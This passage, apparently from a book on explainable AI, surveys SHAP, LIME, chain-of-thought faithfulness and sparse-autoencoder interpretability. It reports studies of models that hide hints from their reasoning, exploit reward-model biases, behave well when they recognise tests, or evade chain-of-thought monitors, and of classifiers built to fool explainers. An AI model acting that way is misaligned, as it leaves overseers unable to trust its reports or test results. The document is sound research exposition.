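SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, does not draw a line through nearby inputs. It divides the credit for an output among the features, using a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a team's winnings among its members. The share of feature i is

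φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features and S runs over every set of features that leaves out i. To find v(S), we fix the features in S at the values in the case we are explaining, let the others vary as they do in a comparison group called the baseline, and take the network's average output. The second bracket is therefore what feature i adds to the set S. The first bracket is a weight, and it equals the chance that exactly the features in S come before i when we put all the features in random order.

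Suppose a network scores loan applicants on their income and savings. The average score is 10. It rises to 40 if we fix only the income at one applicant's value, to 20 if we fix only the savings, and to 70 if we fix both. Income adds 30 if we fix it first and 50 if we fix it second, so its share is the average, 40. Savings add 10 if we fix them first and 30 if we fix them second, so their share is 20. The shares add up to 60, which is the difference between the applicant's score and the average score.

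### Must a surrogate be wrong?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that explanations from a simplified model, or surrogate, "must be wrong". If a surrogate matched the network on every input, we could use it instead. So any surrogate for a network that we do need must disagree with it somewhere. If a surrogate agrees with the network in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and a patient or defendant may not know whether their case is one of them.

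This is a good reason to prefer simple models where they work as well as networks, and Rudin thinks they often do. It is a weaker reason to think that surrogates can't explain networks. A surrogate that is wrong for some inputs may still be right for the one being explained, as g(x) = −x is for −3. And a simple model that matched a network perfectly would both make the network unnecessary and explain what it computes, as "absolute value" does for the network with 1,000 hidden units.

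A second objection would apply even to a surrogate whose predictions always matched the network's. Schuster and Boge (2025) hold that trustworthy explanations have to reflect the processes behind a network's predictions, and a surrogate can make the same predictions through different processes. If everyone in a rich neighbourhood has a high income, a surrogate that uses income may match a network that uses only addresses. The surrogate would then mislead an applicant into thinking that a raise would help. LIME can avoid this mistake, because it can change the income in an application without changing the address.

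In 2021, Babic and colleagues wrote in *Science* that methods like LIME offer rationales that are not necessarily the actual reasons for a prediction, and called the methods' apparent advantage "fool's gold". Fleisher calls this the rationalisation objection and states it as an argument with three premises. The premises are that surrogate models compute a different function from the network, that they do not reproduce its outputs perfectly, and that anything with both of these faults probably gives us no significant understanding of the network. Fleisher accepts the first two but rejects the third, because many respectable scientific models have the same faults.

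### Useful falsehoods

An idealisation is a deliberate falsehood in a scientific model. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure P and volume V to its amount n and temperature T, where R is a constant. It treats gas molecules as perfectly elastic spheres that take up almost no space and do not attract each other. The philosopher Catherine Elgin, whom Fleisher follows, points out that no such molecules exist. Learning the law still improves a student's understanding of gases.

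Angela Potochnik, another philosopher Fleisher relies on, gives a more extreme example. Vampire bats have to feed every night, and a bat that finds nothing may get regurgitated blood from another. To explain how this generosity could evolve, biologists model it as a game in which two players meet repeatedly and each does better in the long run by returning favours. The model assumes asexual reproduction and an infinite population of bats. Potochnik thinks these false assumptions help us understand the behaviour because they remove the effects of chance and let us see the pattern of returned favours.

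Fleisher finds three benefits of idealisation in LIME. Its linear model is simple enough to understand. Setting the influence of some features to zero signals that they make no important difference. Restricting the model to small changes in the input keeps the focus on the patterns people care about, since a loan applicant can more easily change her income a little than a lot.

One of LIME's successes supports this. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. When the classifier called a husky a wolf, LIME highlighted the snow. Before seeing LIME's output, 10 of 27 students who had taken a machine learning course said they trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. LIME's linear model was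 a false description of the classifier, but it helped more of the students recognize that the classifier was using snow.

In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) replies that Fleisher shows only that LIME aims at idealisation, not that it succeeds. A false assumption in a model can also do harm. In 2021 a Dutch health institute simplified its model of nitrogen pollution by assuming that nitrogen from roads spreads only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travels much further. As a result, farmers received too much of the blame, and the institute later removed the assumption. By contrast, physicists can show that collisions and attractions between molecules hardly affect a gas at low pressure and high temperature, so they know when they can safely ignore these effects.

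Sullivan suggests tests for whether a surrogate distorts only what makes no difference to the network's decisions. One test checks whether the surrogate gives the same output as the network for every input. In a comparison she cites, the best method agreed with the network about 85 per cent of the time, and LIME often did worse. Another test removes the features the surrogate treats as irrelevant and checks whether the network's decision stays the same. If the classifier uses only the snow, it should still label the image "wolf" when we grey out the animal.

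LIME can fail badly when someone designs a classifier to fool it. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that discriminated by race on real people's records but used a harmless feature on records that looked artificial. LIME and SHAP learn about a classifier mainly from altered records, many of which look artificial, so they often reported that the classifier relied on the harmless feature. The ideal gas law doesn't have this problem, because gases don't behave differently when someone studies them using a simplified model.

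Fleisher concedes that LIME and SHAP can disagree about which features mattered most, and that successful uses may be rare at present. Fleisher claims only that a surrogate can in principle give us understanding. These examples don't refute that, but the claim doesn't assure a loan applicant that the explanation they got from a particular surrogate is reliable.

### What a feature's score cannot tell us

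A positive SHAP score can be no better than a guess at whether raising the feature would raise the output, although people often read it as a sign that it would. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for every method that is complete and linear, which includes SHAP and another popular method, Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the network's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate contributions from the features, each feature's score depends only on its own contribution.

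In a network with one input, completeness alone settles the score:

φ = f(x) − (average of f over the baseline)

For the absolute-value network at x = −3, with the single input 0 as the baseline, the score is 3 − 0 = 3. This score is positive, but raising the input to −2 lowers the output to 2.

A second network's output might rise steadily from 2 at x = −4 to 4 at x = −2 and then fall to 0 at x = 0. At x = −3 its output is 3, so its score is also 3. But in this network, raising the input to −2 raises the output, so someone who knew only the score couldn't tell which network they had.

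The score also depends on the baseline. If we compare −3 with inputs spread evenly from −6 to 6, the absolute-value network's average output is 3, the same as its output for −3, so the score is 0. A doctor or a bank might conclude that the input doesn't matter, even though it alone determines the output.

The theorem generalises the example. Suppose someone wants to decide between two hypotheses about what happens when a feature changes slightly, and sees only its score. Their specificity is the chance that they correctly keep the first hypothesis when it is true, and their sensitivity is the chance that they correctly reject it when the second is true. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all the networks that fit each hypothesis. Whatever rule the person uses to read the score,

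specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin and ignoring the score gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. The proof shows that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some network has both, because its behaviour further away can be adjusted, as in the example. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes inputs outside the neighbourhood and that the possible networks include enough functions made of straight pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

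Worst cases may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a family of very simple curves, under certain conditions on the baseline, they proved that the sign of the score is misleading between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets and chose 20 examples. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and checked whether its score had predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing, both at predicting whether an increase would raise the output and at identifying features that hardly affected it. LIME and other local methods could do better on simple tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

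These results show that the defence of LIME does not extend to every method that produces a list of important features. They do not refute Fleisher, whose main example is LIME, because the theorem does not cover it. They also show that a true score can mislead people. A SHAP score of 3 for the absolute-value network is true, since the output is 3 above the baseline, but people go wrong when they use it to predict what happens when a feature changes. For that, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the network again, as many times as necessary.

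### Putting surrogates to the test

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, want the same discipline for every explanation based on such methods. They compare untested explanations to the "just so stories" of biologists who invent an evolutionary purpose for every trait. With enough effort, somebody can always think of a purpose, so a story's plausibility is weak evidence that it is true.

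A good test is one for which rival explanations predict different results. Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water, which a vital force in living things could have explained. He then saw particles of lifeless material jiggle in the same way, which should not have happened if a vital force caused the motion. We can test explanations of the wolf classifier in the same way. LIME's highlighted patches suggest that it detects snow, but it may instead respond to the outline of the animal against a pale background. If we show it empty snowfields, the first explanation predicts the answer "wolf" and the second does not.

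Boge and Mosig focus mainly on what networks can teach us about the world, where testing is harder. Suppose a surrogate suggests that a network recognises tumours by a certain texture. Doctors might conclude that the texture is related to the disease, but the original images may have been unusual. Only new experiments can show whether the conclusion is right. They give the history of scurvy as a warning. An eighteenth-century trial showed that lemons cured the disease, but for more than a century nobody could explain why the remedy sometimes failed, for instance when people boiled the juice or stored it in copper. The discovery of vitamin C explained both the cure and the failures.

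Claims about the network itself are much easier to test, because anyone who can run it can try new inputs in seconds, whereas biologists cannot rerun the evolution of vampire bats. This gives surrogates an advantage over most idealised models in science, provided that people run the tests.

### Explanation by reasons

LIME and SHAP give numbers, but people who ask why they were refused a loan usually want a reason. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe Lucie, whose bank rejects her mortgage application because a neural network has given her a credit score of 550. The network has ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections, and her application consists of about 100,000 whole numbers. The bank offers to show her everything, including the calculation from the first layer to the last. She points to the number 13,483 in the middle and asks what it shows about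 her, and the bank replies that by itself it doesn't mean anything.

Telling Lucie how the bank trained the network, on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored, does not help either. She wants to know whether *she* got 550 because of her low income, her late credit card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. The bank can show her where each of these appears in the input, but it can't say how the network assessed them.

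One of the old human assessors could have told Lucie, "Your income is too low for this loan." We often explain people's decisions by what they believe and want, without knowing anything about their neurons. If networks had reasons in this sense, their weights might be as irrelevant to Lucie as the assessor's neurons.

Philosophers disagree about whether methods like LIME reveal a network's reasons. John Zerilli and, separately, Baum and colleagues have argued that they do, while Graff argues against this view in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*.

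Even a person's reason explains an action only if it caused the action, as the philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1963. Somebody can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. An assessor may know that Lucie's income is low but turn her down because he dislikes her French films. Her low income would justify the decision but not explain it. Fleisher makes a related point about what a bank owes its customers. If it tells an applicant that her income was too low, that should be what actually drove the decision.

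### Asking the model

A language model can answer Lucie's question in plain English, and its answer may sound like the assessor's. Whether that answer explains the decision depends partly on when the model writes it. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and everything it has already written becomes part of the input for the next piece. If it writes its reasoning before the decision, the reasoning can influence the decision. An explanation written afterwards cannot have caused the decision, though it might still describe the cause correctly.

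In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic give an example where it does not. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, to add 36 and 59, and used attribution graphs to trace which of its internal features contributed to the answer. The model worked along two paths at once. One estimated that the sum was about 92. The other worked out only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives one ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer.

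When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This method is correct and is the one schoolchildren learn, but the model had used a different one. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but learned to add through whatever adjustments to its weights produced right answers, and that nothing in training required the two to match.

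The example is one sum on one small model, which wrote no reasoning before it answered. Many newer models, known as reasoning models, write out a long chain of thought first. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought reveals what influenced its answer in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. They then selected the cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint. The hint had almost certainly caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should include this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the hint in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The figures fell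 to 20 and 29 per cent for hints that raised ethical concerns, such as one that presented the answer as obtained through unauthorised access to a computer system.

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to mention a hint, its chain of thought was on average longer than when it did mention one, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. The researchers also trained a model on tasks where following a wrong hint earned a reward. It learned to follow the hints in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the six tasks it mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

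A test like this can show that a chain of thought omits a cause, but not that everything in it is irrelevant. The model may have worked through the question as it wrote, even if the hint decided the final answer. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested the influence of the written steps more directly. They inserted a mistake into a model's chain of thought, or cut it short, and checked whether the answer changed. These edits are interventions in Woodward's sense, made on sentences instead of activations. On some tasks the answer often changed, so the model was relying on what it had written. On others it hardly ever did, which suggests that the text had little influence on the answer.

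In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues tested how often models reason unfaithfully without planted hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. Such systematic contradictions appeared in 13 per cent of the pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on. The low rate does not mean that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought are faithful in general, because a model can be consistent and still leave out what influenced it. In the other experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned only a quarter of the hints.

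A model's written reasoning seems to reveal much more about how it reached an answer when the model needed that reasoning to get there. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, distinguish reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that computes it. A model needs no written steps to follow a hint that simply names the answer. When Emmons and colleagues made the hints harder to use, so that working out the answer took several steps, the models wrote those steps down. The models could learn to hide what they were doing, but only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

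A chain of thought is therefore most likely to explain an answer that the model could not have reached without it. But models differ in how much they can work out without writing anything down, and a more capable model may no longer need to write steps that an earlier one did. A chain of thought is also least helpful where people like Lucie need it most, because a model can judge somebody unfavorably for their taste in films without several steps of written work.

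### Do people do any better?

In an experiment from the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical. The share of shoppers who chose each pair rose from left to right, from 12 to 17, 31 and 40 per cent, so position seems to have made a large difference. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and almost everyone denied that it could have had an effect when asked directly.

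Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a sincere but false account of one's own behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in such cases work out a plausible reason for someone to choose a pair of stockings and report that, without observing the causes of their own choice. The shoppers' answers resemble the model's explanation about carrying the 1, which was also a plausible account of how somebody might add 36 and 59.

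People may still explain themselves more reliably than models do. Nisbett and Wilson chose a situation in which people were likely to go wrong, as Chen and colleagues did for models, so neither experiment measures how often stated reasons are false in ordinary life. A person who has just added 36 and 59 on paper can usually say correctly whether they carried a 1. We also know roughly which human reports to distrust, because we have long experience of other people and resemble them. A language model learned its explanations from people but may reach its answers by quite different methods, so what we know about human reports may not apply to it.

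On the other hand, a model's stated reason is much easier to check than a person's. If an assessor says he refused Lucie because of her income, nobody can make him forget her application and consider it afresh with a higher income. The bank can do this with a language model a thousand times. If the model refuses her at every income but accepts her once the bank removes the French films from her application, its stated reason was false. If raising her income is enough to change the decision, income was at least part of the reason, and the bank can then test whether the films also mattered.

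## How much of a large network has been explained so far?

A bank can test whether income affected a language model's decision by resubmitting the same application with a higher income, but this doesn't show how the model got from the income to a refusal. To learn that, researchers have to find meaningful parts of the model and work out how they interact. They have come close to doing this for tiny networks that do clock arithmetic, but a large language model has billions of weights and does thousands of different things.

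### Why one unit seems to do several jobs

Hidden units, or neurons, are the obvious parts of a network to explain first. Some have a clear role, like the curve detectors in InceptionV1, but another unit in that network responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) calls a unit polysemantic if it responds to several, often unrelated concepts. A circuit made of such units is hard to interpret because nobody can tell which of a unit's roles matters at a given moment.

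The usual explanation of polysemantic units is a hypothesis called superposition, which Elhage and colleagues studied in toy networks. A network may need to represent more features than it has units. It can do so by giving each feature a pattern of activations across several units instead of a unit of its own. Take two units, whose activations can be negative, and three features:

| Feature present | First unit | Second unit |
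|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The next layer can check for A by multiplying the two activations by A's pattern, adding the results and turning negative totals into 0. If only A is present, the total is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The same check using B's pattern gives −0.5 × 1 + 0.87 × 0 = −0.5, which becomes 0. The check for C also gives 0. The next layer can therefore distinguish three features using two units, although a person watching the first unit would see it react to all three.

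This arrangement is less accurate when features occur together. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the checks for A and B each give about 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is what makes units hard to read, researchers might be able to undo it with a second network. A sparse autoencoder takes the activations of one layer, passes them through a much wider hidden layer and tries to reproduce them at the other end. Training makes the following quantity small:

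‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

Here x stands for the original activations and x̂ for the autoencoder's copy, so the first term measures the copying error. The non-negative numbers f₁, f₂ and so on are the activations of the autoencoder's hidden units. The second term penalises the autoencoder for using many of these units at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

An autoencoder with three hidden units could learn the three patterns in the table, with each unit standing for one feature. For a language model, researchers train autoencoders with thousands or millions of hidden units, which they also call features. They look at the passages of text that activate each unit and give it a label such as "Texas". The label is a guess from these examples and can be wrong.

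An autoencoder breaks up the activations at one point in a network but does not show how one feature affects another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder in *Circuit Tracing*. Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and layers of hidden units, which process the information at each word. The transcoder learns to predict the outputs of the hidden-unit layers from their inputs, again using features that are mostly inactive.

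Putting the transcoder in place of the hidden units produces a "replacement model". For a small language model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next word as the original for only half of the test texts. Ameisen and colleagues deal with this one text at a time. They add whatever correction is needed to make the replacement match the original exactly on that text, and they copy the original's pattern of attention. With attention fixed, the influence of a feature s on a later feature t is a simple product:

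influence = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 3 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", so it contributes 2 × 3 = 6. If a "capital" feature contributes another 2, the total is 8, and three quarters of it comes from "Texas".

An attribution graph shows the active features as points and these influences as arrows. A short text can produce millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential points. They can typically remove nine out of ten while losing about a fifth of the behaviour the graph accounts for. Hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows often remain, and researchers then group related features by hand.

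### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that misdescribed how it had added 36 and 59. They used a transcoder with 30 million features. In their introductory example, the model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or first identified the state and then its capital.

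The graph contained both steps. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital. Together these led to "Austin". But the graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on the original model.

When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the features for naming a capital and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they directly suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that was not a capital.

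In the most telling test, Lindsey and colleagues ran the same sentence with Oakland instead of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. They then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is hard to explain if the model had only memorised that sentences about Dallas end in "Austin".

Some of the other results are weaker evidence than they look. When Lindsey and colleagues intervene, they hold the earlier layers at chosen values, which guarantees that some effects between features will agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer, which the method does not guarantee.

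The explanation is also incomplete, even for this one word. The graph includes direct arrows from Dallas to Austin that skip Texas, so the model took a shortcut as well as the two steps. Some late features made "Austin" less likely, and the researchers are unsure why. In Woodward's terms, the experiments identify a real cause of the answer and show what would have happened if that cause had been different, but they do not identify all the causes.

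The study also covers behaviours, such as writing rhymes, as well as single answers. The researchers gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Features for the words "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". Suppressing these features at the line break and activating one for "green" changed which word the model was likely to end on, but doing the same at other points had no effect. The researchers found such planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

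They also studied a model that another team had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers. For example, the system gave higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. A feature for the biases was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the 100 when they removed the conversational format. Suppressing this and related features cut the chance of the extra verse from about 48 to 12 per cent. But these features did not explain everything the model had learned. When the model recommended adding chocolate to soup, other features had most of the influence, as if training had also taught it to put chocolate in any recipe.

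### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the findings cover only a small fraction of what the model does. Ameisen and colleagues describe several reasons for the failures.

The largest gap is attention. Suppose a text mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". The model presumably attended to that word because it came just after "Aunt", but the graph doesn't show this. Similarly, when the model correctly chose 1945 from a list of years for the end of the Second World War, the graph didn't show how it identified the right one. The method copies the pattern of attention from the original model, so it cannot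 explain how the pattern arose.

A second gap comes from the corrections that make the replacement model match the original. They influence other points in the graph, but nobody can interpret them or trace where they came from. In one case, scrambled spelling and capital letters disguised a request to write malware, and the model refused it. The graph consisted almost entirely of corrections at the scrambled words, so the researchers could not find out what had triggered the refusal.

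The graphs also show only active features, though inactive ones can matter just as much. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has features for being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, and features for familiar people and facts suppress them. To explain why the model made something up, researchers may have to explain why the features for being unable to answer were inactive.

Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 texts that the model continues with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active in all of them, but found only features that were active in some. Larger transcoders had narrower features.

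Finally, a replacement model may reproduce the original's activations through different computations. Schuster and Boge raise this objection to surrogate models, and it applies here too, although the transcoder has to match the original at every layer and not just in its final answer. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this problem by disturbing both models in the same way. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew substantially over further layers. They conclude that their circuits may be right only "at a very coarse level".

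### The setbacks of 2025

Other results from 2025 raised doubts about the features themselves. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, using the same data and changing only the random starting weights. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, but only around 30 per cent were shared between runs. If autoencoders uncovered a fixed set of features in the network, the sets should have overlapped much more.

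The number of features also depends partly on the size of the autoencoder the researcher chooses. A larger one often splits one feature into several narrower ones, as the transcoders did with "during". Williams and colleagues, who doubt that a network has one true decomposition, do not think this has to be a problem. That is a good reply to the worry about splitting but a weaker one to the worry about differences between runs, because Paulo and Belrose's autoencoders were all the same size and still found mostly different features.

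A more serious problem is that when researchers trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, many of the features looked much like those from trained networks. The usual summary scores often did not distinguish the two. One possible reason is that the text already has the structure that the autoencoder finds. A random network receives the same numbers every time the word "Texas" occurs, so an autoencoder could find a clear "Texas" feature even though the network does nothing useful with it. Some features of trained networks clearly came from learning, but a readable label was not enough to identify them.

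This objection is weaker against the Dallas case than against a list of labelled features. Swapping Texas for California changed the answer to California's capital, and a random network contains no information about capitals that a swap could redirect. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust features that nobody has tested by intervention, but not those that have passed such a test.

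Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether the features were useful for detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training examples. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which take a weighted sum of a network's activations and compare it with a threshold. Probes also take little compute, and the team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that autoencoders at first seemed promising for tasks such as spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but that simple methods achieved similar results.

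These comparisons test detection more than explanation, since a probe can succeed without showing what the network uses. Still, the DeepMind team had predicted that a detector built from interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar requests, as it should if those features were the ones that mattered. The prediction turned out to be mostly false.

### Should researchers aim for a complete explanation?

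Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the whole programme was a mistake. They saw little practical return from years of work and a series of promising methods that disappointed. They thought this was because a large model is a complex system, and it may be impossible to compress its workings into an account short enough for a person to grasp. They recommended starting from high-level patterns in a network instead of its smallest parts, just as meteorologists forecast the weather without following every molecule of air.

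Williams and colleagues reject the charge that mechanistic interpretability is "reductionist", because a mechanism can have large parts as well as small ones. The Texas features in the Dallas case, for example, were a group that researchers had assembled by hand, several steps removed from single weights. This answers the complaint about levels but not the one about compression, since there may be no short account at any level. The hundreds of points in a pruned graph for a single word are some evidence that there is none.

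Some researchers in the field have also come to doubt that large networks can be fully reverse-engineered. Neel Nanda, who led the work on clock arithmetic, runs DeepMind's interpretability team. According to the introduction to an interview by Wiblin, he now thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead". In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They wrote that even near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed "far out of reach", though they could not rule out that it would work with more time and investment.

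They defended the more modest aim of using partial understanding to solve particular safety problems and measuring progress by tasks with a clear result. They had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders copied activations, without knowing how accurate a copy had to be before they could learn anything about the network from it.

Their main example of the new approach is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model's rate of misbehaviour fell to 0 per cent. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a pattern of activations linked to recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. This explains one behaviour, the perfect score, by one of its causes. It does not explain how the model recognised the tests, which nobody needed to know to check the model's safety.

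The announcement drew criticism from both sides. Hendrycks commented that the outcome had been "entirely foreseeable". Another commenter objected that important discoveries seldom come from people who plan for impact within ten years, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would change. Both comments are partly about how to spend researchers' time. Whether a complete explanation is possible is a separate question from whether it would be worth the effort, so a team's change of plan is only indirect evidence about whether networks can be explained.

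### Networks with most of their weights removed

Researchers can also train networks that are less tangled to begin with. In 2025 a team at OpenAI trained small language models in which almost all the weights had to be 0, so that each unit had only a few connections. The team then took simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the same kind of mark that opened it, and removed every part of the model that the task didn't need. This often left a small circuit whose units stood for recognisable things, with few connections between them.

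These are some of the most complete explanations of a behaviour in any language model, but the behaviours are narrow and the models are small. Among models with the same number of nonzero weights, the more interpretable ones were less capable. Making the models larger improved this trade-off, but the team had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The results show that some language models have parts a person can follow, but commercial models, which companies train without this restriction on their weights, may not have such parts.

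### Back to single units

In 2026 several teams returned to studying ordinary units, which most researchers had given up on. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported that circuits made of these units could be as small as circuits made of an autoencoder's features. This conflicts with the findings of Ameisen and colleagues, whose transcoders had done substantially better than strongly active units on every measure they used. The two teams studied different models, so their results may not be directly comparable.

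The largest claim came in October from Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that superposition was the wrong explanation and that most units are understandable as they are. It counts a unit's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". From preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain mysterious. Three years earlier, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's units interpretable by its most generous measure.

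Better tools and newer models account for some of the difference. Cammarata also thinks researchers misread what they saw. During training, some units first respond to one feature and later to related ones as well. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Without that history, the unit looks like a random mixture. The unit for cats and cars now seems to respond to a V shape that both share, according to *MIT Technology Review*, as summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026).

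Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. If "things with a V shape" counts as one job, almost any set of inputs might share some property that would also count. Such a label is informative only if it predicts new cases, such as whether the unit will respond to a V-shaped collar.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on another Qwen model. AI agents wrote a description of each unit they studied, and a second model used it to predict whether the unit would respond strongly to a passage. The predictions were right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is fairly easy because a unit for Colorado should seldom respond to a random passage. In a harder test, the researchers removed a unit's strong activations and replaced them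 with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage.

They also found that most activations have little effect at any given moment. In the parts of the model they tested, they set the weakest 92.2 per cent to 0 for each piece of text, and the model's error in predicting the next word rose by only 2.9 per cent. The pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) ran the same test on 23 models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* reports that larger models needed a smaller share of their units but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent between the smallest model and the largest, while the number rose about twentyfold. So explanations of single outputs may get longer as models grow, even if each unit is easy to describe.

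In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, suggest another reason why units looked confusing. A unit can seem to have two jobs when judged only by what activates it, even if it adds the same thing to the model's output each time. For example, one unit in a version of Llama 3.1 responds to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases.

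The researchers also studied how models recall facts. They usually had to change many units before a model got a fact wrong, but those units mostly stood for concepts related to the fact. So an explanation of why a model knows that Austin is in Texas might be long but still readable.

Single units, unlike the features of a sparse autoencoder, need no extra training. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used single units to detect harmful text. The units generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had altered.

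Not everyone thinks clean units would make networks much easier to explain. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. It also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work.

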